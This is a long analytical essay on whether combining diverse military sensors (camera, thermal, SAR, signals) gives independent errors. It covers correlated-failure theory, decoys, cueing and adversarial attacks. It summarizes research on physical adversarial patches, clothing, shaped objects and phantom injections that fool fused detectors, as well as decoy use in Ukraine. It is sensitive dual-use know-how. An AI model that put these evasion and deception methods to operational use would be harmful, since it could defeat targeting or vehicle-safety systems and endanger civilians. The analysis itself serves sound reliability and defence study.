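Suppose two sensors each err on 5% of non-targets, half of which appear by day and half by night, and that their errors are independent within each period. If both err 1% of the time by day and 9% at night, they err together on 0.41% of cases, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent overall. If one instead errs 9% of the time by day and 1% at night, the joint rate drops to 0.09%. A camera that errs more in the dark and a thermal imager that errs more on sun-heated roofs and rocks might behave like this. Premise 2 brings this kind of pairing to mind.

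Bishop measured negative correlation between failures in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. He took part in a study using program versions whose faults could be switched on and off individually. He counted how often each pair of faults caused failures together and compared this with the number expected if the faults were independent. Some pairs coincided far more often than expected and others far less. In the strongly negatively correlated pairs, one fault could only produce a wrong "1" and the other only a wrong "0", so one program failed only when the correct value was 0 and the other only when it was 1.

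Sensors can have the same sort of biased errors. A signals sensor tends to miss a target vehicle that isn't transmitting, but silence alone doesn't cause it to falsely flag a lorry as a target. If another sensor falsely flags lorries in the same conditions, the two sensors' errors don't coincide because they affect different classes of object.

Littlewood and colleagues nevertheless see no way at present to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They also warn against choosing channels for their diversity alone. If the second method is much worse than the first, a pair that uses both may fail more often than two channels that both use the first. But two individually worse methods may make a better pair if they differ enough.

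Under a majority vote, diverse sensors can do worse than identical ones. Suppose three rare conditions each make up 1% of cases, and under each condition a different two of the three sensors are always wrong. Each sensor is then wrong in 2% of cases, but the majority is wrong in 3%. With three sensors of a single type, all failing in the same 2% of cases, the majority would be wrong in only 2%. Littlewood and colleagues note the same possibility for diverse programs.

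### Channels that measure different quantities

The programs in these experiments all received the same data, whereas a camera and a radar receive different data. Engineers use the term functional diversity for channels that differ in what they measure as well as in how they process it. Functional diversity is the closest counterpart in safety engineering to a mix of sensor types, and many engineers expect it to work better than ordinary design diversity.

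Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999), in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, asked whether functional diversity justifies assuming that failures are independent. Their example is a protection system in which one channel decides from pressure and the other from temperature. They make the strong assumption that, for any given combination of pressure and temperature, one channel's failure gives no information about the other's.

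Even so, the joint failure rate is an average over the combinations that actually occur:

joint failure rate = sum of θ₁(p) × θ₂(t) × f(p, t)

Here θ₁(p) is the difficulty of pressure p for the first channel, θ₂(t) is the difficulty of temperature t for the second, and f(p, t) is the probability that p and t occur together. Pressure and temperature don't vary independently, because they describe the same reactor. A leak in the cooling system, for instance, can push both readings into an unusual range at once, where both channels may be more likely to fail. If pressure and temperature were independent, the sum would reduce to the product of the two average failure rates.

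Independent inputs guarantee the product rule, but the rule can also hold without them if the covariance happens to be zero. Littlewood and colleagues, however, consider positive correlation a strong possibility and argue that anyone who claims independence is making a strong claim about the two difficulty functions. They still regard functional diversity as good practice.

In *Design Diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini consider a system in which a thorough analysis has found no direct source of common failures, such as a software module used in both channels. They still find it unrealistic to claim that the channels fail independently, because the difficulty of the cases can vary for both channels at once.

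The argument for functional diversity is stronger for breakdowns than for wrong answers. Littlewood and colleagues explain in their earlier review that using different equipment reduces the correlation between physical failures of sensors and transmission lines, but gives no assurance about design faults in the processing. A camera and a radar will seldom break down for the same reason, but their classifiers can mistake the same lorry for a launcher even when both sensors are working perfectly.

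The models can also overestimate how independent the teams are. Eckhardt and Lee assume that teams don't influence each other. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that developers often share an education and reference books, and that a change to the specification reaches every team. These shared influences aren't always harmful. A correction that removes a mistake from every version makes each one more reliable, though it may also spread one view of the problem. Salako and Strigini therefore treat isolating the teams as a trade-off.

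### What each pair of sensors shares

In target recognition, the object and the scene around it connect the sensors' measurements, as the reactor connects the two measurements in the pressure and temperature example. The table shows how pairs of sensors differ and what they still share.

| Pair | What differs | What can still block or mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and thermal | Reflected light and emitted heat. Darkness affects mainly the camera, and cooling affects only the thermal imager. | Thick fog, cloud, foliage or terrain in the line of sight; a poor viewing angle; a non-target with a similar outline |
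| Visible and SAR | Reflected light and microwave echoes from the object's surfaces. Darkness, fog and cloud affect mainly the camera. | Terrain, dense foliage, crowded surroundings; a non-target of similar size and shape |
| Thermal and SAR | Emitted heat and microwave echoes. Cooling affects only the thermal imager, and movement distorts mainly the SAR image. | Terrain, dense foliage, crowded surroundings; a recently driven metal vehicle of similar shape |
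| Imaging and signals | The object's appearance and its own transmissions. Radio silence affects only the receiver. | Terrain that blocks light and radio waves; crowding that makes association uncertain; a non-target of similar shape with the same transmitter |

Visible and thermal cameras have the most difficult conditions in common. Both form an image through optics, and engineers often put them on the same mount, so they view the target from the same angle. If the hull hides the missile rails from that angle, the rails are missing from both images. Thermal infrared often passes through haze and smoke better than visible light does, but thick fog weakens both.

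A camera and a SAR have much less weather trouble in common, but they still observe the same metal structure. If a lorry has a long, tilted rack of steel pipes, the rack can resemble missile rails in a photograph. In a SAR image, the right angles where the rack joins the bed can produce a line of bright points like those from a launcher. The two sensors measure different physical properties, as premise 1 requires, but the rack's shape determines both measurements.

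Replacing the camera with a thermal imager solves the problem of darkness, but the pipe lorry and the launcher still have similar shapes. If someone has just driven the lorry to the site, its engine and exhaust are also hot, which makes it look more like the launcher that drove for an hour and stopped beside the wood.

A signals sensor differs most from the other three, since the shape of the lorry has no effect on it. A receiver that detects search radars should not flag a lorry that carries none, but it also misses a real launcher whose crew keeps the radar off. The protection against false matches is weaker at sea, where a warship may carry the same commercial navigation radar as a fishing boat. Detecting that radar is then no evidence that the vessel is a warship, and a civilian vessel of similar size could also produce a false match on the imaging sensors.

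### An invented example with weather

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose every object is a non-target and each sensor must output "target" or "non-target" even when its data are poor, so every error is a misidentification. Clear days make up 60% of cases, nights 30% and fog 10%. Within each condition, the errors of different sensors are independent.

| Condition | Share of cases | Visible wrong | Thermal wrong | Radar wrong | Visible and thermal both wrong | Visible and radar both wrong |
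|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 60% | 2% | 4% | 10% | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| Night | 30% | 30% | 4% | 10% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Fog | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 16% | 4% |
| All cases | 100% | 14.2% | 7.6% | 10% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The visible and thermal cameras are both wrong in 2.0% of cases, but multiplying their average error rates gives 1.1%. Fog causes the difference, as about 80% of the joint errors happen in the tenth of cases with fog.

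The thermal imager has a lower average error rate than the radar, 7.6% compared with 10%. But the radar is the better sensor to pair with the camera, because it doesn't get worse in the fog and darkness that cause most of the camera's errors.

Multiplying the average failure probabilities of the camera and the radar gives the correct probability that both fail, 1.4%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) explain why in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*. If the difficulty of the cases doesn't vary for one channel, its failures are independent of the other channel's, however much difficulty varies for the other. One sensor whose failure probability doesn't change with the weather is therefore enough to remove the correlation that weather would otherwise cause.

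They also offer a method for the common case where engineers know one channel's failure rate in each condition but only the average rate for the other. To find the worst possible joint failure rate, an analyst assigns as many of the second channel's failures as possible to the condition where the first has its highest failure rate, then to the condition with the next highest, until all are assigned.

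Suppose the tester knows the thermal imager's error rate in each condition but only the camera's overall error rate, 14.2%. In the worst case, the camera is always wrong in fog, which accounts for 10 of the 14.2 percentage points. The other 4.2 points fall on clear days or nights, when the thermal imager errs 4% of the time. The joint error rate would then be about 4.2%. That is about twice the true rate in this example and nearly four times the rate calculated by assuming overall independence, but it is an upper limit if the errors are independent within each condition. If the second sensor is the radar instead, the limit is 1.4%, because the radar's error rate is the same in every condition.

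Better sensors may still fail together. Suppose engineers reduce the thermal imager's error rate from 4% to 1% on clear days and at night, but cannot improve it in fog. Its average error rate falls by more than a third, from 7.6% to 4.9%, but the rate at which it and the camera both err falls by only about 15%, from 2.0% to 1.7%. The camera is now also wrong in 35% of the cases in which the thermal imager errs, up from 26%.

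Reliability engineers often use a shortcut called the β-factor, the probability that when one channel fails, a common cause has also disabled the others. Littlewood reports values from 0.07 to 0.4 from an earlier study of hardware and questions whether the factor stays constant as channels improve. If engineers mostly correct errors that only one channel makes, shared errors become a larger proportion of those that remain.

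The software evidence on this point is mixed. In their 2001 conference paper, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini compared two experiments. In the Knight–Leveson data, more reliable programs seemed to gain more from being combined. In the other experiment, the gain was smaller in conditions where the individual programs were more reliable.

### Hard objects within each kind of weather

The radar's error rate is a steady 10% across weather conditions, but this could be an average over many easy objects and a few very hard ones. Bishop and colleagues warn that even their worst-case calculation can be too optimistic if difficulty varies within a category, as it may here.

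Suppose the invented example also includes some accidental look-alikes, such as the lorry with the pipe rack. (An opponent can also build look-alikes on purpose.) The accidental ones make up 2% of all cases, spread evenly over the three kinds of weather, and each sensor misidentifies 80% of them, independently of the other sensors. The other 98% of cases have the same error rates as before.

The radar's average error rate rises only from 10% to 11.4%, but the joint error rate of the camera and the radar nearly doubles, from 1.4% to about 2.7%. The calculation is:

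0.98 × 1.42% + 0.02 × 80% × 80% = 2.67%

A tester who sorted the results only by weather would miss the dependence between the radar's errors and the camera's. The radar's error rate would be 11.4% on clear days, at night and in fog, so its errors would still look independent of the camera's. Multiplying the two sensors' average error rates would give a joint rate of 1.8%, about a third below the true one. To find the dependence, the tester would have to count joint errors directly or sort the results by type of object as well.

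Look-alikes limit the protection gained by adding the thermal imager. Without look-alikes, all three sensors are wrong together in 0.2% of cases. With look-alikes, the rate is about 1.2%, and more than four-fifths of these joint errors involve look-alikes. As more sensors have to agree before the system declares a target, objects that mislead every sensor make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Fog matters less when all three sensors must agree, because the radar rejects most of the non-targets that the two cameras get wrong in fog.

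For the same reason, the type of sensor added matters more than the number of sensors. Another imaging sensor would probably have trouble with the same pipe lorry, while a signals sensor would not.

### What tests under cloud and low light measure

Researchers who combine optical and SAR images in one detector often test it with degraded inputs. They may cover the optical image with cloud, darken it, add speckle (the grainy pattern caused by interference between echoes) to the SAR image, or remove one of the images. They then compare the combined detector's detection score with those of detectors that use only one kind of image.

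If the combined detector keeps a high score under cloud, the radar is supplying information that the optical image lacks. This is good evidence that the two sensors have complementary strengths (premise 2), but not that their errors are independent, because the score does not measure how often both are wrong about the same object.

In the invented example, the camera errs 40% of the time in fog and the radar 10%. A fused detector that learned to rely entirely on the radar in fog would cut the error rate from 40% to 10%, which would look like a large success for fusion. The improvement would be the same whether the camera was right about every object the radar got wrong or wrong about all of them, so it is compatible with any joint error rate in fog from 0 to 10%.

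A test with a missing image has the same limitation. It shows how well the detector works with the remaining sensor, which matters if a camera breaks or cloud moves in, but it doesn't show how often the camera and radar both flag the same non-target when both images are available. A commander who treats agreement between the two sensors as confirmation needs to know that rate. Researchers could often measure it with the same image pairs if they scored a separate detector for each sensor.

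## Whether a deceiver must fool every sensor

Premise 4 of the argument from diversity is that a deceiver must defeat each sensor separately. The joint errors discussed so far came from weather, darkness and chance resemblance, which don't depend on what sensors an army has bought. An opponent, however, can find out which sensors the army has and arrange the scene to deceive them.

### The cost of each extra signature

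Suppose an army wants to build a copy of the air-defence vehicle beside the wood. To fool a camera, the copy needs the right outline and paint. To fool a thermal imager, it also needs warmth where the engine deck and exhaust would be. It needs surfaces that return microwaves from roughly the right places to fool a SAR, and a transmitter with the right frequency and pulse pattern to fool a signals sensor. Each addition costs money, adds weight, requires a different skill and gives the crew another thing that can break.

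Measures against different sensors can also interfere with each other. The coating in AGARD's example hides a vehicle's heat but strengthens its laser return. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to hide people from visible and thermal detectors at once. The layer that altered the thermal image blocked 30% of the light from the printed pattern, which made the pattern less effective against the camera.

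Using a separate device against each sensor has other drawbacks. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) considered using stickers against a camera and laser pulses against a lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser light. They rejected the combination because it would cost more, be easier to notice and require precise timing.

A missing signature can make a decoy much less effective. In the earlier example of 100,000 objects, a double detection by two sensors with independent errors was right about 77% of the time. If 1,000 decoys that copy only the vehicle's outline are added, and the camera flags 80% of them but the radar only 5%, as it does with any non-target, about 40 decoys fool both sensors. A double detection is still right about 74% of the time. If the decoys also return convincing radar echoes, so that the radar flags 80%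 of them too, about 640 fool both sensors and a double detection is right only about 48% of the time.

Premise 4 is strongest here, because the deceiver gains little without the second signature and has to pay extra for it. Whether the extra cost deters anyone depends on what the deception is worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a decoy without heat has a 10% chance of drawing a $100,000 missile, and that heat raises the chance to 30%. Adding heat then wastes another $20,000 of the enemy's missiles on average, so a heater that costs a few hundred dollars is well worth buying.

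### Hiding a target and faking one

The number of sensors a deceiver must defeat also depends on the fusion rule and on the purpose of the deception.

| Purpose | If every sensor must flag the object (AND rule) | If one sensor is enough (OR rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a real target | Defeat any one sensor | Defeat every sensor |
| Create a false target | Fool every sensor | Fool any one sensor |

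Under either rule, premise 4 holds for only one of these purposes. A commander who requires every sensor to agree makes false targets hard to create, but lets a crew hide a real launcher by defeating whichever sensor is easiest to defeat. If the rule requires a match from the signals sensor, the crew only has to switch off the search radar.

### Why tests on ordinary scenes don't predict deception

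In ordinary use, the joint error rate is an average of θ₁(x) × θ₂(x), where θ₁(x) and θ₂(x) are the two sensors' error probabilities in case x, so rare cases have little effect on it. But an opponent may be able to bring about a case that rarely occurs by chance, so the relevant measure under deception is the largest value of θ₁(x) × θ₂(x) among the cases the opponent can arrange.

In the invented example with look-alikes, each sensor misidentified 80% of them. An opponent who puts a look-alike in front of the camera and the radar therefore fools both 64% of the time, which is 24 times the joint error rate of 2.7% measured on ordinary scenes. Adding the thermal imager cuts the measured joint error rate by more than half, to about 1.2%, but cuts the opponent's success rate by only a fifth, to 51%. A longer test on ordinary scenes would measure the joint error rates more precisely, but it would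 not help the tester estimate the opponent's success rates.

Zhu and colleagues compared random and optimized patterns on real clothing. They filmed five volunteers with a visible-light camera and a thermal camera. The volunteers wore ordinary clothes, clothes with a random visible and thermal pattern, or clothes with a pattern that a program had optimized to defeat person detectors. Averaged across detectors, the miss rate was 14% for both ordinary clothes and random patterns, and 71% for the optimized pattern. A tester who tried only random patterns would have concluded that patterned clothing made no difference.

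### What one physical change affects

Concealment hides a real object, while a decoy imitates one that isn't there. A false signal puts misleading energy into a sensor, such as an imitation radar transmission meant for a signals sensor, or a false transponder reply. An adversarial pattern is designed to mislead a classifier by exploiting how a neural network has learned to recognize objects, and may look meaningless to a person.

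| Kind of deception | What one change can affect together | What usually takes a separate measure |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | A metal roof can block the view of a camera, a thermal imager and a SAR. | The object's own transmissions |
| Decoy | Its shape gives a camera the right outline and, if the surface reflects microwaves, gives a SAR an echo. | Engine heat, and radio or radar emissions |
| False signal | Usually only the sensor that receives it | Every other sensor |
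| Adversarial pattern | Print or paint affects mainly a visible camera. A change of shape can affect a camera, a thermal imager and a lidar. | Transmissions, and often radar echoes |

False signals fit premise 4 best, since each one normally reaches only one type of sensor. Changes of shape fit it worst. The lorry with the pipe rack resembled a launcher to both the camera and the radar by accident, and a deceiver can produce the same effect on purpose. Cao and colleagues point out that a sticker changes an object's colours but hardly affects lidar returns, whereas a new shape changes both the camera image and the lidar returns.

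### Experiments against several sensors at once

Nearly all the experiments concern road vehicles and pedestrians. Designers of self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar on the assumption that nobody can attack every sensor at once. Cao and colleagues tested this assumption with a single printed object of a kind drivers expect on a road, such as a traffic cone. They used an optimization program to alter its shape so that a car would fail to detect it and drive into it. They did this with full knowledge of the fusion software, which came from two open-source driving systems.

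In computer tests with three types of object, each added to 100 recorded driving scenes, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. An object designed against one fusion algorithm also worked against others about 75% of the time on average.

The physical tests were smaller. With a real lidar on a vehicle, the printed object escaped detection in 107 of 108 frames, though repeated frames of one object provide less evidence than 108 independent trials. A real object was tested against a real camera and lidar together only in a miniature set-up, where it escaped both sensors at 17 or 18 of 20 positions (85–90%).

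In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used a single patch to hide pedestrians from both a visible-light detector and an infrared detector. Their program searched for a good patch shape and scored each candidate by whichever detector it affected less, so a shape that defeated only one detector scored poorly. The search required only the detectors' confidence scores, not details of how they worked.

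The patch succeeded 73.33% of the time against one detector design, YOLOv3, and 69.17% against another, Faster R-CNN. These are not separate rates for visible and infrared. Wei and colleagues report that the patch worked in physical tests at various angles and distances. It may work less well against other detectors. Zhu and colleagues tested a closely related patch from Wei's group against newer detectors, which missed volunteers holding it only 21–33% of the time, compared with 9–20% for volunteers in ordinary clothes.

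Adding a third sensor did not remove the problem. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, describes 2024 work by Y. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (a different Zhu) showing that specially made objects could interfere with camera, lidar and radar at the same time and get past the checks that redundancy was supposed to provide.

Developers have since replaced the detectors tested in these results from 2021 to 2024. The clothing experiment is more recent and has the largest physical test of the group, with 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images taken indoors and outdoors, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The clothing defeated the detectors 99.6% of the time on average in computer tests, compared with 71% in the physical tests. None of the eight defences that Zhu and colleagues tried brought the success rate below 70%.

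They also compared detectors that fuse the two images with a pair of separate detectors, one for each image. In the physical tests, the clothing defeated the fused detectors 74–79% of the time, the separate visible detector 61.2% and the separate thermal detector 64.4%. If the last two rates come from the same image pairs, both detectors must have missed the wearer in at least 25.6% of those pairs, because the rates add up to 125.6%. If the two detectors' errors were independent, both would miss the same person in ordinary clothes only about 1% of the time.

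Separate detectors gave some protection against a deceiver who had prepared for the wrong system. In computer tests, clothing designed against one fused detector defeated one pair of separate detectors no more than 1% of the time, but a second pair 49–92% of the time. Zhu and colleagues then designed a pattern against several systems at once, including the first pair. It defeated that pair 96% of the time and the second pair, which was not used in the design, 99% of the time. The earlier protection therefore came from the deceiver's ignorance of the system, and the physical difference between light and heat did little to preserve it once the pattern was designed against several systems.

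All of these attacks hide real objects. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) instead tried to create a false one, which is much closer to misidentification. They inserted a false car or pedestrian into both the camera image and the lidar data of 400 recorded driving scenes, at matching positions. The detection software accepted 342 of the 400 false objects (85.5%), including 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians.

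Khan and Hasan built no hardware. They assumed that an attacker could produce both false signals, keep them aligned as the car moved, and deliver them within the short interval in which the system combines its data. Premise 4 relies on these tasks being difficult, so the experiment shows what would happen if someone managed them but doesn't test the premise directly.

The experiment also lacks a comparison in which only one sensor receives false data. Khan and colleagues' own review lists the experiment's detection network, PointPillars, among the algorithms that work on lidar data, so the false lidar points might have produced most of the 342 detections without the false image. Other known attacks can influence a fused result through a single sensor.

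None of this measures how a fielded military system would perform. Military sensors usually work at far longer range than 15 metres, and they look for vehicles or ships more often than for pedestrians crossing a road. An army also has more time and money for deception than a university laboratory, so the laboratory results could understate how well deception works as well as overstate it. Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing among the main gaps in the research, and note that most studies attack one sensor at a time.

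### Radar recognition

Research on SAR is closer to military use but further from a physical test. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated a tank with radar reflectors placed on and around it to stop a classifier from recognizing it. Earlier simulations had assumed that the deceiver knew the radar's viewing angle. Lemeire and colleagues instead searched for arrangements that worked over a range of angles. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the classifier, the simulated attack succeeded 69.1% of the time.

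They say nobody has yet physically demonstrated this kind of attack on SAR recognition. Flying a radar past real reflectors would introduce placement errors, ground clutter and imaging errors that a simulation may represent poorly.

The study contains support for both sides of premise 4. Lemeire and colleagues note that tricks designed for cameras don't transfer directly to SAR, because the physics of the measurement is different. But they also point out that people tend to rely on software to read SAR images, so a deceiver has less need to make the result look natural. An analyst who would easily spot a badly painted decoy in a photograph may not notice anything wrong with an odd cluster of bright points in a SAR image.

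The simulation involved only SAR, so it doesn't show what a camera would record. Reflectors around a tank might be obvious in a photograph, or they might look like ordinary battlefield debris.

### Decoys in the war in Ukraine

On 24 November 2026 the British newspaper The Telegraph published an investigation into Chinese manufacturers that sell inflatable copies of Russian aircraft, tanks, missile launchers and air-defence equipment. According to TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*, some of the aircraft cost only several hundred dollars. Manufacturers advertise some models as copying heat and radio emissions as well as appearance. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) adds that the range includes shelters that give off heat to suggest military equipment inside.

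If the advertisements are accurate, one cheap product could produce signatures that a camera, a thermal imager and a signals sensor would each detect. But the claims about signatures come from sales material. One of the suppliers, Gauss, also claims that its products have been tested in combat and can deceive radar, according to a social media post reproduced in HuffPost Greece's *Ρωσία*. The Ukrainian outlet Главком notes in *Росія отримала нові приманки для українських дронів* that no one has independently confirmed that all the models work in combat.

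Trade figures don't show how many decoys Russia has bought. The Telegraph found Russian imports from China worth at least $121.8 million under the customs code the manufacturers use, but TechRadar notes that the code also covers camping and sports equipment.

Sellers and reporters made similar claims long before this war. *Russia's attempt to inflate its military* (Rosenberg, 2010) described inflatable Russian missile launchers whose material was supposed to deceive radar and thermal imagers. An undated Forces News report describes Chinese decoys as "not considered that convincing" and treats false transmissions as a possible next improvement.

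There is better evidence that decoys draw fire. A Russian Lancet drone struck a mock Leopard tank in Ukraine's Sumy region, according to Новини Донбасу's *РФ використовує манекени проти FPV-дронів ЗСУ на фронті*. In July 2024 the commander of Ukraine's air force said that Russian missiles had hit decoys of Patriot air-defence systems and aircraft, a statement that Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* repeats from Reuters. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Neither account establishes which sensors the attackers used or whether the decoys copied anything beyond appearance. If the attackers used only a camera, the hits would not be evidence about sensor fusion.

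The same uncertainty surrounds the mannequins that Russian troops have reportedly placed along roads in occupied territory. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes pickup trucks carrying uniformed figures and mock machine guns to imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. Russian military bloggers say that Ukraine uses drones with machine vision on these roads. UNN says the mannequins are probably a response to these drones, but that there is no reliable data on whether they work.

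The link to AI is partly guesswork. Berliner Zeitung traces it to a Ukrainian Telegram channel that published a 12-second video and suggested the link. Russian troops were already using mannequins against human-piloted drones in 2024, according to UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, which again cites The Telegraph. A mannequin that misleads a human pilot needs no special design to mislead a classifier that works from the same video.

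Striped paint on Russian vehicles is a clearer case of deception aimed at software. In a June 2026 report by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a US-funded broadcaster, two outside experts said that unfamiliar patterns might impair automatic recognition. But developers can retrain the software on the new patterns. A second sensor type should also help, because paint wouldn't hide a warm engine from a thermal imager.

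### When disagreement exposes a deception

Defenders of fusion reasonably reply that if a deceiver neglects one sensor, its data will conflict with data from the others. Khan and Hasan describe how designers intend this check to work. The system compares a false lidar object with the camera image, finds no match and rejects the object. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) states the assumption behind such designs, that at least one sensor will usually provide reliable information.

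Checking different types of sensors against each other works against incomplete deceptions. A mannequin without a source of heat should look wrong in a thermal image taken on a cold night, and a rubber launcher with no radar echo should look wrong in a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image. Two cameras would not provide this benefit.

Comparing sensors can't help when the deception itself makes them agree. This happens when every sensor misses the object, as when neither the camera nor the lidar detected the printed cone. It also happens when a deceiver supplies every signature the system checks, as in the simulated phantom.

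Between these extremes, disagreement among sensors is hard to interpret because real targets can also lack signatures. The launcher beside the wood cools down, and its crew may keep the radar off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the camera has found an object equally likely to be a real launcher or a decoy, that 40% of real launchers have gone cold, and that 95% of unheated decoys look cold. If the thermal imager finds no heat, the chance that the object is a decoy rises from 50% to about 70%. That justifies another look, but a system that rejected every cold object would also reject 40% of real launchers.

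Now suppose the decoys have heaters that work 80% of the time. A cold object then has a 33% chance of being a decoy, and a warm one has a 57% chance. Agreement between the camera and the thermal imager is now slight evidence of deception, because the decoys show the expected heat more reliably than the launchers do. An analyst who didn't know about the heaters would draw the wrong conclusion from either result.

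Evidence beyond the usual sensor signatures can help expose decoys. Главком lists signs that have given Russian decoys away, including a sagging gun barrel and the absence of track marks nearby, but warns that Russian troops can make false track marks. Each new check gives the deceiver another signature to copy, though track marks must fit the terrain and the vehicle's supposed route, which may be harder than installing a heater.

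In their 48 studies, Khan and colleagues found no defences that took account of consistency between sensors. Designers could add consistency checks, but they would have to test them against opponents who know about them. Even if a check catches every decoy in last year's collection, the manufacturer may use it to work out what to add next.

### Wasted weapons and deaths

Most decoys are meant to waste an enemy's weapons and attention. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research centre, told The Telegraph that copies are much easier to make than the equipment they imitate, so manufacturers can produce them in quantity. According to El Español, they force Ukraine to use intelligence resources to check each target and may lead it to fire precision weapons at decoys.

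The harm is far greater if a deception makes a protected object look like a target. Someone could give a civilian lorry the signatures of a launcher, or place a convincing decoy next to an occupied house. The sensors might agree just as they would on a rubber launcher in a field, but the attack would kill people. None of the experiments described here tests this. Most measure how often a detector misses something, and in those that produced phantom cars and pedestrians, the phantoms appeared where there was nothing to hit.

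For that reason, a military can't judge the danger of deception by counting wasted missiles. A fusion rule that accepts one decoy in ten might be tolerable where every decoy stands alone on an airfield but unacceptable in a town, even with the same sensors and error rates.

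## How one sensor's cue can mislead the next

Premise 5 of the argument from diversity is that cueing, fusion and training preserve the separation between the sensors. Cueing is the first to test because it comes first in the chain. When engineers test a camera and a radar separately, they choose what each sensor observes. In service, the radar often determines what the camera observes, and the camera's operator usually knows why the camera has turned.

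### From a radar contact to a camera image

For the air-defence vehicle beside the wood, a cueing chain might run as follows:

1. A wide-area radar scans the district and detects a compact, strong echo at the edge of the trees. (A signals sensor could start the chain instead, by detecting the vehicle's search radar.)
2. Software converts the detection into an estimated position with a margin of error, and often adds a provisional class such as "possible launcher".
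3. A data link carries the position to an aircraft with a camera, which takes some seconds.
4. The camera turns to the position and zooms in.
5. A classifier or a person examines the object nearest the expected position and decides whether it is a launcher.

Cueing is necessary because a camera that shows fine detail covers only a small area at a time. At a distance of 10 km, a camera with a one-degree field of view covers a strip about 175 metres wide. To sweep a 90-degree sector in three rows, it needs 270 images, which take nine minutes at two seconds each. The vehicle may have left by then. If the radar narrows the search to three degrees, the camera needs only nine images, which take 18 seconds.

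Kalandros, Trailović and colleagues note in *Tutorial on Multisensor Management and Fusion Algorithms for Target Tracking* that adding sensors can overwhelm both the tracking software and people such as fighter pilots. Systems therefore often need a program that decides which sensor to point at which target.

### Objects that the first sensor misses

If the radar misses the launcher, the camera never turns towards it. Suppose the radar detects 90% of targets and the camera recognizes 90% of those it is pointed at. If their misses are independent, the chain finds 81% of targets, the same as under the AND rule. Improving the camera to 99% raises the share found to 89%, and even a perfect camera could not raise it above 90%. If the radar detects only 30% of vehicles under dense trees, the chain will find at most 30% of them, even where a camera could have seen between the branches.

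Cueing also leaves gaps in the data needed to detect this problem. The paired trials described earlier need a result from both sensors for every object, but a cued camera produces no result for objects the radar didn't flag. An analyst therefore can't tell from the logs which of the radar's missed targets the camera would have caught, or which other non-targets it would have falsely flagged. Without those results, the analyst can't calculate the correlation between the sensors' errors, however many missions the logs cover.

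A missed target can leave little evidence of why the sensors missed it, as a drone attack in Kuwait illustrates. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba. A US Army review found that neither radar nor other defensive measures had detected it, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the findings as saying, "None of the sensors picked it up." These accounts don't establish whether any of the other sensors depended on a radar cue. Each sensor may have searched and failed, or some may never have pointed at the drone, and in both cases there would be no detection on record.

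### A harder sample for the camera

The objects that a radar passes on are not a random sample. Suppose a district contains 1,000 objects, one of which is a target. The radar falsely flags 5% of the 999 non-targets, or about 50, and cues the camera to each. Suppose also that the camera falsely flagged 5% of ordinary non-targets in tests. If the same rate applied to these 50, the camera would confirm 2.5 of them on average.

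The radar flags objects that return echoes like a vehicle's. Some of these are lorries, tractors and metal sheds, which may also look like a launcher in the camera image. If the radar wrongly flags 50 objects and the camera confirms 20% of them, the two sensors together produce 10 false identifications.

The selection can also help the camera reject false alarms. If the radar's false alarms are mostly wire fences and steel culverts, which look nothing like a vehicle in a photograph, the camera might confirm only 1% of them. The table gives the result for each confirmation rate, assuming the chain finds the real target 81% of the time.

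| Share of the radar's false alarms that the camera confirms | False identifications | Chance that a confirmed object is the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | about 62% |
| 5% | 2.5 | about 24% |
| 20% | 10 | about 7% |

The camera's measured error rate of 5% can be accurate in all three cases. In the worst case, the camera errs on 20% of the 50 objects that the radar passes and on about 4.2% of the other 949, for an overall rate of 5%. The developer tested the camera on a fair sample of all non-targets, but the system uses it only on those the radar passes.

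This dependence between the sensors would exist even without cueing. If both sensors had examined all 999 non-targets, they would have had 10 false alarms in common, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.16. With cueing, however, the developer needs to know the camera's error rate on objects that the radar has already flagged.

Raising the radar's detection threshold may reduce false identifications less than expected. Suppose the radar produces 50 false alarms and the camera wrongly confirms 10 of them. A higher threshold cuts the false alarms to 10, but these are the most vehicle-like, and the camera confirms six. False alarms fall by 80%, but false identifications fall by only 40%. The radar will also miss more real targets.

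### The right reading on the wrong object

A chain can produce a false identification even if both sensors are correct. Suppose a receiver correctly identifies a launcher's search radar but can give only its direction. The launcher is behind a wood, and a heavy lorry is parked in front of the wood on the same bearing. The camera turns to that bearing and correctly reports a heavy lorry. If the software assigns both readings to one object, it will report a launcher at the lorry's position. Tests of the receiver and the camera would find no fault in either.

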